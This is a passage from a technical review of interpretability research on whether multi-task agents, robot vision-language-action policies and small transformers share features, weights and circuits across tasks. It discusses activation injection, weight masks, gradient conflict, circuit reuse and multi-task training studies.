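The researchers recorded a policy's activations during a source task, then copied them into the same policy during another task in a different scene. In π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action positions and every timestep. They then checked whether each action was closer to the one from the source task or to the one the policy would normally take in the new scene. Excluding near-ties, they found that it was closer to the source task's action 99.6% of the time. The policy succeeded at the new task in only 2.6%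 of runs.

The results for other policies need more careful interpretation. X-VLA followed the source task 99.8% of the time, but that figure excludes the 60% of timesteps counted as near-ties. SmolVLA followed it 52.1% of the time overall, but the rate was 78.6% when the researchers injected activations into its action expert and 25.6% when they injected them into its vision-language part. GR00T followed the source task 57.0% of the time when measured by the similarity of its actions, but only 6.7% when measured by the velocity of the robot's hand.

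Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies tie movements to absolute positions in the workspace. A test on a real robot arm seems to support this. They trained π0.5 on the arm, recorded activations from one task, then moved the source object 10–15 cm and injected the recorded activations. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on air.

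But this result may reflect the injection more than how the policy normally works. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Overwriting them leaves the network little or no chance to use the new scene, so even a policy that computes its reach from the object's position should repeat the recorded movement. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position, so the physical policy could adapt its movements to where the object was, at least over this range.

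The injections do show that the late activations represent a particular movement in space, not an abstract goal such as "pick up the cup" that the remaining layers could apply to a new scene. This is unsurprising so close to the output. Robustness tests cited by Grant and colleagues are better evidence that the policies memorise positions. In these tests, small changes to object positions in LIBERO reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to 38% or less. This evidence is still indirect, because a policy can fail in a new situation for other reasons.

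### When the instruction makes no difference

Grant and colleagues also changed the instruction while keeping the scene the same. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of runs on LIBERO's object tasks, compared with 91.0% normally. On the goal tasks, where the scene gives fewer clues about what to do, it succeeded in only 5.8%, compared with 92.6%. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, reached 96.0% on the object tasks without an instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

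Policies differ in how much they depend on language. SmolVLA failed all 500 object-task runs without an instruction, but a version trained on another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded in 82% of the easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. The researchers conclude that four of the five VLA policies rely less on language than on vision when the scene makes the goal clear.

Instructions can be decoded from a policy's activations even when they don't affect its behaviour. A linear probe on the late layers of each VLA policy could tell with more than 99% accuracy whether the instruction was correct, empty or altered in one of several ways. Instruction features could therefore be shared at the second strength but not the third.

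Grant and colleagues' results with single features are similarly uneven. Removing one feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept–task combinations they tested, depending on the policy. But in most layers of the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of removals cut success by half or more. At almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's action expert, fewer than 10% did. The importance of a typical feature thus varies greatly between policies, which is another reason not to compare policies only by how many general features they have.

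Jin and colleagues cite the study's first version for the finding that SAEs must process each token separately to preserve a VLA policy's actions, but in the current version this depends on the policy and on how researchers put the SAE's output back into the network. For π0.5, replacing activations with the output of an SAE that averaged over action tokens reduced success to 3%, compared with 81% for a per-token SAE. For SmolVLA the choice made almost no difference, and X-VLA did better with averaging. Swann and colleagues averaged over PaliGemma's input tokens, so the π0.5 result doesn't apply directly to their SAEs. It does show that averaging can remove information a policy needs.

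### Do steering directions work on other tasks?

Researchers have also found directions for particular properties without counting features. In 2025, Häon and colleagues changed how fast robots moved and how high they lifted objects by fixing the activity of selected neurons in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a variant of π0. In 2026, Buurmeijer and colleagues used linear probes to read properties of π0.5's state and actions, then made the smallest change to the activations that would give a property a chosen value. These interventions could change how the robot grasped and which object it chose.

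Grant and colleagues describe both methods as editing one direction while the task stays the same. Success within one task doesn't show that a direction found there would work on another. Showing that would require the cross-task steering test described earlier.

Jin and colleagues tried the neuron method on a real robot running π0.5. They steered the policy with directions associated with the words "red" and "yellow" while giving it the instruction "Approach the chips", which names no colour. Steering did not consistently move the arm towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. This suggests that the method doesn't work reliably for every policy and property, but the experiment didn't test whether directions for speed or height transfer between tasks.

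In one set of experiments, amplifying one action-expert feature raised the height of a lifted bowl by 6.1 cm, and amplifying another raised it by 7.2 cm in a different task. The robot still succeeded every time. These effects on movement are precise, but the experiments amplified a different feature in each task, so the results don't show that either feature controls height in both.

### What carries over to gridworld agents

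Gridworld researchers could adopt the tests used in the robot studies, but the numbers from those studies are a poor guide to what gridworld agents contain. A VLA policy starts from a pretrained model that already has many features for images and words, so some of the policy's general features could be inherited. The maze and BabyAI transformers learned all their features from their tasks. Swann and colleagues found that SAE features from PaliGemma's pretrained image encoder had quite different activation patterns from the robot policy's features, so the grasping features probably formed during robot training. But they did not make the same comparison with the whole pretrained vision-language model.

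The amount of data also differs. LIBERO has about 42 demonstrations per task, while Yun and colleagues trained their BabyAI agents on a million runs with randomly generated rooms. Small robot datasets make it easier for a policy to memorise scenes, and easier for an SAE to learn features that respond to them. LIBERO has only about 20 visual environments, and its tasks mostly involve grasping and moving objects. This could both increase the number of memorised scene features and make the same grasping features useful in nearly every task.

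Finally, LIBERO often changes the instruction, the objects and their arrangement together. A feature that is active in one task could represent its scene, its target or a stored movement, and researchers cannot tell which from its coverage. In gridworlds, researchers can vary rooms and instructions independently and calculate coverage separately for each. A feature for "the target is a key" should be active in many rooms but only under some instructions. If a feature represents a memorised room, it should be active only in that room, under many instructions. Robot studies that count episodes would give both features low coverage and might label both as memorised.

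## Do different tasks use the same weights and circuits?

Two tasks can share a feature even if different attention heads compute it in each, as in the earlier "wall ahead" example. The agent may also use different weights in each task to turn the feature into an action. Probes and steering experiments on the feature's direction could give the same results whether or not the tasks share these heads and weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) similarly note in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that two tasks can use the same neuron but activate it through different weights. Researchers therefore have to compare the weights, neurons or circuits themselves to find out whether tasks share them.

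### Finding the weights that a task needs

Csordás and colleagues developed a method for finding the weights that a trained network needs for one task. It learns a weight mask, which assigns each weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (remove):

1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight i an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability σ(lᵢ) of keeping that weight. This probability starts at 0.9.
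3. Run the network on one task only, with masks drawn at random from these probabilities, and adjust the numbers to minimise the task's error plus α Σ lᵢ. The added term pushes every weight towards removal, so mainly the weights that help with the task survive.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for another task on the same frozen network, and compare the two masks.

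The mask can only keep or remove a weight. If it could also rescale weights, it might change the function that the network computes.

The usual measure of overlap is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one mask. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, the "go to" mask keeps 300, the "pick up" mask keeps 500, and 200 weights are in both. Then 600 weights are in at least one mask, and the overlap is 200 / 600 = 0.33. Two random masks of the same sizes would share about 150 weights, giving an overlap of 150 / 650 = 0.23, so 0.33 is only modestly above chance.

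The measure also depends on the sizes of the masks. If all 300 "go to" weights were among the 500 "pick up" weights, the overlap would be only 0.6, even though "go to" would have no weights of its own. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 1 here.

Testing the agent on one task with the other task's mask gives more direct evidence. If the agent fails at "pick up" with the "go to" mask, "pick up" needs something that the mask removed. The researcher can also invert the mask, removing exactly the weights that "go to" needs. If the agent can still do "pick up" missions, it doesn't need any of those weights for them. If it fails, the two tasks may share a whole computation or just a few essential weights near the output.

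Masks can be misleading in two ways. If a network has two copies of a wall detector and normally uses both in every task, the masks for two tasks might each keep a different copy, making it look as if the tasks use separate circuits. Learning a mask also involves choosing whether to keep each weight, so the search might assemble a function that the full network never used. Learning masks on an untrained copy of the network would be a useful control, as training probes on one is.

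### Specialised weights without reuse

Csordás and colleagues used their masks to test whether a network uses different weights for very different functions (specialisation) and the same weights each time it carries out the same function (reuse).

To test specialisation, the researchers trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits of the result). Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which one to perform. In both networks, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, so there was some specialisation. The overlap is hard to interpret, however, because multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the overlap could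 not have exceeded 1 / 3.8 = 0.26.

When run with the wrong mask, the feedforward network tended to perform the operation the mask was for instead of the requested one, so it seems to compute the two operations fairly separately. The LSTM tended to produce invalid outputs, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

To test reuse, the researchers gave networks four numbers and had them compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use the same weights for both pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 1%.

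| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Everything except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Everything except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The 1% results are weak evidence about reuse. The two sums have different input units, so a mask for one can remove the other's input weights, and the network would then fail even if it had a shared adder in the middle. The inverted masks are much better evidence. After the researchers removed every weight in the mask for a + b, both networks could still compute c + d with at least 94% accuracy, so they had evidently learned addition twice.

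Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are similar. They suggest that routing data to a shared module is hard for ordinary networks to learn because the same weights must both route and transform the data.

This may be less of a problem for transformers, which apply the same weights at every token position. A transformer that received the two pairs at different positions could use one adder for both without learning any special routing. But it could still learn the same computation twice if the inputs use different kinds of token, such as a maze written with new cell names. A gridworld agent that uses one vocabulary and one set of actions for every task should be more likely to share computation across tasks, at least in the first and last layers.

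Csordás and colleagues also analysed transformers on SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates written commands into sequences of actions. This is closer to what an instruction-following agent does. The networks learned special weights for certain combinations of commands, even though those combinations followed the same rules as the others. The study shows that training can produce separate weights for the same rules, but it is several years old and used small networks, so it doesn't show that current agents have them.

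### When tasks pull the same weights in different directions

Other researchers have studied sharing through its effect on training. A task's gradient shows which way to change each weight to reduce that task's error. If "go to" missions push a weight up and "pick up" missions push it down, their gradients conflict, and an update that helps one task may harm the other.

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmoDT*, measured this conflict in Prompt-DT, a decision transformer that identifies its task from a short piece of a demonstration. They compared each task's gradient with the average gradient over all tasks:

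H = (1 / NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ · ĝⱼ) / (|gᵢⱼ| · |ĝⱼ|),

where N is the number of tasks, K the number of weights, gᵢⱼ task i's gradient for weight j, and ĝⱼ the average gradient for that weight. Each term is +1 if the task and the average push the weight in the same direction and −1 if they push it in opposite directions. A score of 0.2 therefore means that they agree in 60% of cases.

The tasks came from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 robot-arm tasks. The score was much lower when Prompt-DT trained on all 50 tasks than when it trained on five, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing conflict. But part of the drop comes from how the score is calculated. Each task's gradient is compared with an average that includes it, and its share of that average is a fifth with five tasks but only a fiftieth with 50. Even if the gradients were unrelated and normally distributed with equal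 spread, the expected score would fall from about 0.30 to 0.09.

The score also ignores gradient size. If two tasks used almost entirely separate weights, each would have tiny gradients on the other's weights, and the signs of these could disagree at random. The score would then be low even though the tasks barely interfered with each other, so it is a poor measure of how many weights they share.

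Conflict can also be temporary. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) studied recurrent networks at bifurcations, the moments in training when a network's dynamics change qualitatively, as when a stable state splits in two. Near a bifurcation, a single direction of change can dominate learning. Parts of a task that align with this direction improve quickly, while others may get worse. Gradients recorded at that point might therefore be weak evidence of how the finished network divides its computation.

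### What task masks gain

Hu and colleagues tried to reduce conflict with HarmoDT, a method that trains with a separate mask for each task. Each mask switches off a fixed share of the weights for its task. At intervals during training, HarmoDT scores every weight by how well the task's gradient agrees with the average and by how important the weight is to the task. It then switches off the weights with the worst scores for that task and switches back on an equal number that now agree well.

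Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Conflict-Resolution Decision Transformer for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these masks remove too many weights. In an experiment with 15 tasks, HarmoDT switched off about 1,550 weights that were among the most important for a task, and restoring them raised success by 4–5%. The proportion of conflicting weights also differed between tasks, reaching 40–45% in some, but HarmoDT switched off 20% for every task.

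The SoCo-DT method lets the share of masked weights vary between tasks and gives each conflicting weight a soft mask value between 0 and 1, based on the weight's importance. In the published equations, this value only scales how much the task can change the weight during training. The weight stays switched off when the network computes that task's actions.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on data containing many expert demonstrations ("near-optimal") and on data with more early, unskilled behaviour ("sub-optimal"). The table gives average success rates in percent, using the best version of HarmoDT in each setting.

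| Method | 30 tasks, near-optimal | 30 tasks, sub-optimal | 50 tasks, near-optimal | 50 tasks, sub-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT, no masks | 71.3 | 54.3 | 71.6 | 51.4 |
| HarmoDT | 81.6 | 62.3 | 78.8 | 57.5 |
| SoCo-DT | 87.4 | 69.6 | 85.9 | 67.2 |

With five tasks and near-optimal data, all three methods succeeded every time, so masks made no difference there.

It is unclear how much of SoCo-DT's advantage comes from soft masks. On 30 tasks with near-optimal data, success fell to 72.0% when the researchers replaced the soft masks with hard ones, and to about 76% when they removed either of the method's two other main components. All of these results are below HarmoDT's 81.6%, so the advantage seems to depend on combining all three components.

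These scores show that separating tasks can help, but not that an ordinary multi-task transformer separates them by itself. HarmoDT and SoCo-DT impose the masks during training, whereas Prompt-DT, the ordinary model in this comparison, has none. If Prompt-DT had already used separate weights for each task, the masks would presumably have helped less. To check, a researcher could freeze a trained Prompt-DT and then learn a mask for each task, as Csordás and colleagues did with their networks.

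Masks may also help because they give the network the exact identity of the task, which Prompt-DT has to infer from its demonstration. *Task-Aware Harmony Multi-Task Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that HarmoDT's performance drops considerably when it isn't given the task's identity. Hu and colleagues found that even random masks can improve success. A random mask contains no information about which tasks conflict, so part of the gain may come from any separation at all, or simply from a clear task label.

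Imposed masks also leave most of the network shared between any two tasks. If each mask switches off 20% of the weights, two masks together switch off at most 40%, so the two tasks share at least 60%. HarmoDT's success is therefore evidence for a mixture of shared and separate weights, not for 50 separate policies.

Fan and colleagues went further towards sharing by grouping tasks with similar gradients and giving each group one mask. A small separate network predicts the group, so the agent needs no task label. With 50 tasks, ten groups worked better than a separate mask for each task. This doesn't prove that tasks within a group use the same circuits, because having fewer groups also makes the right group easier to predict.

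### Neurons that matter in many tasks

Older work compares individual neurons. In *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play several Atari games with one network. The agents used an LSTM, so this work is background rather than direct evidence about transformer agents, but the same tests could be applied to them.

The researchers ran agents trained on six games for ten episodes of each game. They counted a neuron as firing at a time step if the absolute value of its output was at least 0.3, and as active in a game if it fired in at least 1% of time steps. Many of the neurons were active in most of the six games. The low 1% threshold can catch neurons that detect rare events, but it also counts a neuron as active in two games if it fires 1% of the time in one and 60% in the other.

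In another test, Sharma and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the percentage change in each game's score. They called a neuron task-agnostic if it was about equally important in many games. Their agents, which trained more on games they were playing badly, had some task-specific neurons but many task-agnostic ones. A baseline agent that chose its training games uniformly at random had fewer task-agnostic neurons, and its normalised score on the same six games was less than half as high (0.32 compared with about 0.8).

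This second test needs no firing threshold, but it measures only how evenly a neuron's effect is spread across games, not how large the effect is. The researchers rescaled the changes for each neuron before comparing games, so a neuron that changes every score by 1%, perhaps just through random variation, would look as task-agnostic as one that changes every score by 50%.

Studies of recurrent networks often use a measure called task variance, which is the variance in a neuron's activity across all the inputs of a task, calculated at each time step and averaged over time. Suppose a neuron's activity is always 0.8 in "go to" missions but varies between 0 and 1 in "pick up" missions, depending on the target's position. A firing threshold would count it as active in both tasks, but its task variance would be zero in "go to" and high in "pick up", because it carries information about the input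 only in "pick up".

Comparing task variances shows which neurons respond to the input in several tasks, but not whether the tasks depend on them, so it should accompany ablations. The inputs also need to be equally varied in each task. If the target were usually on the left in "go to" but not in another task, a neuron that encodes the target's direction would have a lower task variance in "go to", even if the agent used the neuron identically in both tasks.

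It also helps to know in advance which computations the tasks share. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018) built 44 tasks from eight operations, such as selecting an object or reading its colour. The paper's recurrent network could do many new tasks without further training. With tasks like these, a researcher could check whether a neuron has high task variance in all the tasks that need a particular operation and low variance in the rest.

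### Two language tasks with much of the same circuit

Unlike masks or lists of active neurons, circuit comparisons can show how components work together. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, which is small by current standards. In the names task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and should name the colour of one of them.

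The researchers used path patching, which replaces an attention head's output with the output it produces on a different input and traces the effect along chosen connections. They worked backwards, starting with the heads that most directly affect the answer and then looking for the heads that influence those.

The circuits have similar stages. In both tasks, early heads detect repeated words, and late "mover" heads copy the answer from the text. The main difference is in the middle, where "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the names task, while "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the object the question is about in the colours task.

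Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. GPT2-Medium has 384 attention heads, so two random sets of this size would overlap by about 4%. Merullo and colleagues point out that circuits don't always overlap this much. In the smaller GPT2-Small, the circuit for names had essentially nothing in common with the circuit for a task where the model reads the year a war began and has to give a later end year. However, attention heads are large components, and Li and Subramani's results, described in the first section, show that circuits can overlap heavily at this level even when they use different neurons.

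The repair experiment is stronger evidence. The model answered only 49.6% of the colours examples correctly, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four attention heads to make the circuit behave as it does in the names task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the names circuit.

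The mover heads therefore respond to an inhibition signal in the same way in both tasks. But the model doesn't normally use the signal successfully in the colours task, so the experiment partly shows what its circuit can do rather than what it usually does. An agent could similarly have a circuit for avoiding walls that would work in every task but fail to activate it properly in some.

### Several rules in one transformer

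Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, studied tasks that are simple enough to specify completely. Their transformers predict the next number in a sequence generated by a rule of the form

qₜ = a₁qₜ₋₁ + a₂qₜ₋₂ (mod 127).

One rule adds the last two numbers, so a₁ and a₂ are both 1. Another uses a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. In one version of the task, a tag before each number names the rule, much as an instruction names an agent's goal. In the other, the network has to infer the rule from the numbers. The same two-layer network could learn ten rules with tags but only two without them, so carrying out the rules was only part of the difficulty.

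For the version without tags, the researchers trained linear probes to identify which of two rules had generated a sequence. The probes did no better than chance in the first layer but were almost perfect in the second layer's MLP (AUROC 0.996–0.999). This is consistent with a network that processes both rules the same way at first and separates them later, but chance-level probe results don't establish that the early processing is shared. One-layer networks could also apply both rules, although probes found no linear sign of the rule at any location tested.

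Further tests showed that the networks had learned the rules instead of recalling whole sequences. Chen and colleagues replaced the start of each sequence with random numbers but kept a short stretch that followed one rule. The networks still predicted the next number with at least 98% accuracy. When a tag named the rule, networks trained on complete sequences followed it every time, even when all the numbers were random.

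The result was different for networks trained with some numbers hidden. In two of four training runs, the network still applied the rule with coefficients 2 and 3 perfectly to random numbers, but it followed the addition rule only 29% of the time in one run and 59% in the other. No numbers were hidden in this test. These networks apparently used a different procedure for addition that also relied on earlier numbers. Such a procedure can work well in training, because valid sequences contain many redundant relations between numbers, but fail on random input. This is evidence that one network can use different methods for two very similar tasks.

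The training data for the two rules also interacted. A network could learn one rule from 30% of its possible examples, but failed when the researchers added 5% of the other rule's examples. In another case, a network could not learn addition from 30% of its possible examples unless it also received half of the other rule's examples. The rules must therefore have affected some of the same weights during training. These experiments do not measure how many weights or circuit components the rules shared after training, which researchers could measure with masks or patching.

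### Comparisons in transformer agents

Few researchers have tested whether transformer agents use the same weights and circuits for different tasks. Spies and colleagues found that the same first-layer attention heads build the map in every maze, but their mazes differed only in layout. Bloom disabled individual heads in a small decision transformer and found that different heads mattered for different target returns, but tested this in only a few situations. In the robot policy OpenVLA, removing features chosen on one task also reduced performance on another, but this doesn't show whether the same weights produced those features in both tasks.

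A small gridworld agent would be practical for comparing complete circuits. A researcher could keep the room and target fixed, change the instruction from "go to" to "pick up", and learn a mask for each instruction on the frozen network. Some overlap in the first and last layers would be expected because the tasks share the same inputs and possible actions. The middle layers would be more informative, especially if the researcher compared individual MLP neurons as well as whole heads. If removing the "go to" weights from the middle layers left "pick up" intact, the agent would have learned a separate navigation circuit for each task, even if one probe could read its position in both.

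## What kinds of training make features shared?

Most of the studies described so far examined networks after training. To find out why features become shared, researchers have to train several networks that differ in one respect, such as the number of tasks, and compare what they represent or how well they generalise. Most of the networks in these experiments answer questions or predict observations instead of choosing actions, so the results are only a guide to what might happen in agents.

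### One world and seven tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. Of the seven tasks, four asked for a number: the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, or the perimeter of a polygon. The other three asked for a compass direction, whether a city lies inside the region enclosed by others, and whether two line segments cross. Each question and its answer formed a short line of text, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The cities' ID numbers were random and the networks never received any coordinates, so they could learn a city's location only from its relations to other cities.

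Park first trained a separate network on each task. Training on the crossing task alone failed, but linear probes could read the coordinates of cities from the other six networks. The arrangement of the cities still differed greatly between these networks, which the probes alone would not have revealed. In plots of the directions of greatest variation, the cities formed threads in the distance network, a sheet in the angle network, and separate clusters in the compass network.

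Training on more tasks made the networks more alike. Park measured this with CKA, the 0-to-1 similarity score described earlier. In the fifth of six layers, some pairs of single-task networks scored as low as 0.48, while all the pairs of two-task networks compared scored above 0.84. Networks with no tasks in common still averaged about 0.85 in the later layers, whether each had trained on two tasks or three, so shared tasks don't fully explain the similarity.

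Park regards this as partial support for the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, which holds that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that can serve them all. But the number of distinct examples also rose with the number of tasks. Each task had a million examples, and every training run went through 42 million rows. A single-task network trained on each example 42 times, while a two-task network trained on twice as many examples 21 times each. Training single-task networks on two million examples would show whether the variety of examples explains some of the convergence.

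Convergence between networks is also different from sharing within one network. Within one network, Park reports that naming a different task before a city barely changed the city's representation. This suggests that a multi-task network has one map for several tasks, although Park did not edit the map to test whether the network uses it in the same way for each task.

Sharing may also have helped the network learn. It failed to learn the crossing task alone, but succeeded when Park paired that task with any other. A likely reason is that the other task led the network to form a map of the cities, which it could then use for the crossing task.

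### Why several tasks can require a map

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) studied networks that receive noisy, distorted observations of a hidden point and must report which side of each of several boundaries it lies on. Each boundary is a separate task. They proved that, under certain conditions, a network that performs enough of these tasks must represent the point's coordinates.

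If the network's probabilities are correct, each one reveals the distance from the point to a boundary. Suppose the uncertainty about the point's position has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the network gives a probability of 84% that the point lies to the right of a vertical line. Its best estimate must then be about 0.1 to the right of the line, because a normal distribution has 84% of its probability on one side of a value one standard deviation from its mean. A horizontal line gives the other coordinate in the same way. For any number of boundaries, the estimate is

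μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ[(σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Ŷ) + b],

where C contains the directions of the boundaries and b their offsets, Ŷ the network's probabilities, σ the noise in one observation and t the number of observations. As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Recovering a point's D coordinates therefore requires at least D tasks, with boundaries in sufficiently different directions. The proof also guarantees that, with many more than D tasks, the network represents the coordinates along nearly perpendicular directions. The argument depends on noise, because without it every probability would be 0 or 1, regardless of the point's distance from the boundary. In experiments, Vafidis and colleagues found that linear probes generalised to unfamiliar points once there were at least D tasks. Transformers generalised better than recurrent networks.

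These networks had to answer all the questions at once from one internal state. A goal-conditioned agent follows one instruction at a time and can discard information its current goal doesn't need, as Yun and colleagues' BabyAI agent seemed to do with distant objects. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that such an agent has a common map, even if it succeeds at many goals.

### New cities that don't join the map

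Park tested whether a network trained on all seven tasks would add new cities to its existing map. These were 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Park fine-tuned the network on 100,000 questions about Atlantis from a single task, along with some of the original data to prevent forgetting. If the network placed the new cities on its shared map, it should be able to answer questions about them in every task.

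The result depended on which task introduced the cities. Fine-tuning on angles substantially improved the network's performance on Atlantis questions in all the tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use the new cities only for distances, even though the data was enough to determine their locations. Each Atlantis city appeared in at least about 1,000 distance questions, and a point can be located from its distances to three known cities that are not in a straight line.

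Park also fine-tuned the network on every pair of tasks, assuming that training on a pair should give results on each task as good as training on the better of its two members alone. Pairs that included distance tended to do worse than this, so the distance questions were actively harmful. Park also used a probe trained on ordinary cities to locate the Atlantis cities. Its errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning had included distances. When Atlantis was in the original training data, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the errors.

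A network can use shared features for familiar items without using them for new items, because fine-tuning only rewards correct answers to the questions in its training data. Suppose a network represents every familiar city by four numbers (x, y, u, v), where x and y are the city's coordinates and u and v are 0. The angle task uses x and y, while the distance task uses x + u and y + v. Both tasks then use the same map for familiar cities, and a probe would find nothing unusual. If fine-tuning then adds a city at (3, 4) using only distance questions, the representation (3, 4, 0, 0) gives the right distances, but so does (0, 0, 3, 4). With the second representation, the angle task would place the city at (0, 0).

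This example illustrates Park's hypothesis that fine-tuning on distances stores new cities in "hidden spaces" outside the common map. Park calls distance a divergent task because networks trained on it alone had representations least similar to those of networks trained on other tasks. Across pairs of tasks, this similarity partly predicted how much fine-tuning on one task helped with the other.

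Park acknowledges that the link is only a correlation. Distance was also the only divergent task, so something else about it could be responsible. An agent could still have the same problem. If it learned about a new object only through "go to" missions, it might not be able to use that knowledge in "pick up" missions, even if the two tasks shared features for all the older objects.

### Up to sixteen tasks on numbers

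*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks and looked for features useful in tasks the networks were not trained on. The tasks in one world involve whole numbers and include addition, finding common divisors and reversing digits. The tasks in the other involve permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. A typical permutation task is to count descents, the places where a number is followed by a smaller one, so the ordering 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents.

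Linear probes generally found more information about the unseen tasks in transformers trained on more tasks. For whole numbers, the probes' average R² (the share of variation they explain) rose from 0.200 with one training task to 0.371 with 16. For permutations, it rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell slightly to 0.301. An untrained transformer scored 0.215 on permutations, so training on one task gave no improvement on average, and training on eight gave a modest one. For whole numbers, simpler networks without attention did not show the trend.

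The permutation probes used the last layer's activations just before the network received the name of the property to calculate, so features at that point can't depend on the requested task. In BabyAI, by contrast, the instruction comes first, so an agent can process the room differently for each goal. A weakness of the permutation probes is that the activations they used can't affect the answer, because later tokens in a standard transformer don't read the last layer's output at earlier positions.

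Whether the networks could learn a new task quickly depended strongly on which tasks they already knew. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned them on 20 examples of the predecessor task, which asks for n − 1:

| Training before the 20 examples | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor (n + 1) | 72.2% |
| The same 8 tasks without successor | 16.6% |
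| 16 tasks, including successor | 21.0% |
| The same 16 tasks, trained for twice as long | 36.1% |

The successor task seems to account for much of the benefit, although the results without it varied widely between runs. Results were worse with 16 tasks than with eight. The total amount of training was fixed, so each of the 16 tasks received half as much, but doubling the total recovered only part of the loss. The eight-task network also learned little about less closely related tasks. From 20 examples, it reached 8.2% on modular addition and 0% on sorting.

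The network trained on 16 tasks did worse than the one trained on eight, even at some of its own training tasks. Its accuracy on addition was 35%, compared with 86%, although the probes found more information about unseen tasks in it. Better probe results therefore don't imply that a network performs better.

Meng and colleagues also measured CKA between permutation networks that were each trained on a single property. Networks trained on mathematically related properties were slightly more similar, with an average CKA of 0.138 compared with 0.090 for other pairs. For example, the descents of a permutation correspond to the recoils of its inverse. When the researchers gave the descents network a permutation and the recoils network its inverse, their representations became more similar. Transforming the inputs to match the mathematical relationship increased similarity for all eight related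 pairs, which is good evidence that the similarity reflects the mathematics.

This pattern was unclear when each network trained on four properties. With 0, 1, 2 or 4 related pairs between two networks' training sets, the average similarity was 0.294, 0.275, 0.266 and 0.365, respectively. These differences could easily be due to chance. The averages are all well above those for single-property networks, as expected from Park's results, but far below the similarity Park found.

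### Recognising a maze or learning it

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, varied the number of environments instead of the number of tasks. They trained world models, networks that predict the next observation from earlier observations and actions, on first-person images from randomly generated mazes that differed in layout, textures, objects and camera position. One training set contained 32,000 mazes and another 128, but both had 320 million frames. The team also made versions of each set with runs of 100 frames instead of 10,000.

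The table gives the accuracy of predictions in decibels, where a difference of 10 means a tenfold difference in squared error.

| Training set | Seen mazes, 1 frame of context | Seen mazes, 10,000 frames | Unseen mazes, 1 frame | Unseen mazes, 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 mazes, long runs | 16.80 | 25.05 | 16.37 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes, long runs | 18.54 | 26.00 | 17.54 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, short runs | 18.57 | 20.48 | 18.45 | 20.31 |
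| 128 mazes, short runs | 19.47 | 21.77 | 18.01 | 19.63 |

With long runs and a full context, the network trained on 128 mazes was the most accurate in mazes it had seen. In unseen mazes, the network trained on 32,000 had about half the squared error of the 128-maze network. But with only one frame of context, the 128-maze network was better even in unseen mazes.

Wang and colleagues explain these results by two ways of using context. In environment recognition, the network stores a separate model of each training environment and uses the context to decide which one applies:

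p(next | context) = Σₑ p(e | context) · pₑ(next),

where e is a stored environment and pₑ its own model. This works well in familiar mazes. In a new one, the network can at best choose the most similar stored maze, and some error remains however long the context is.

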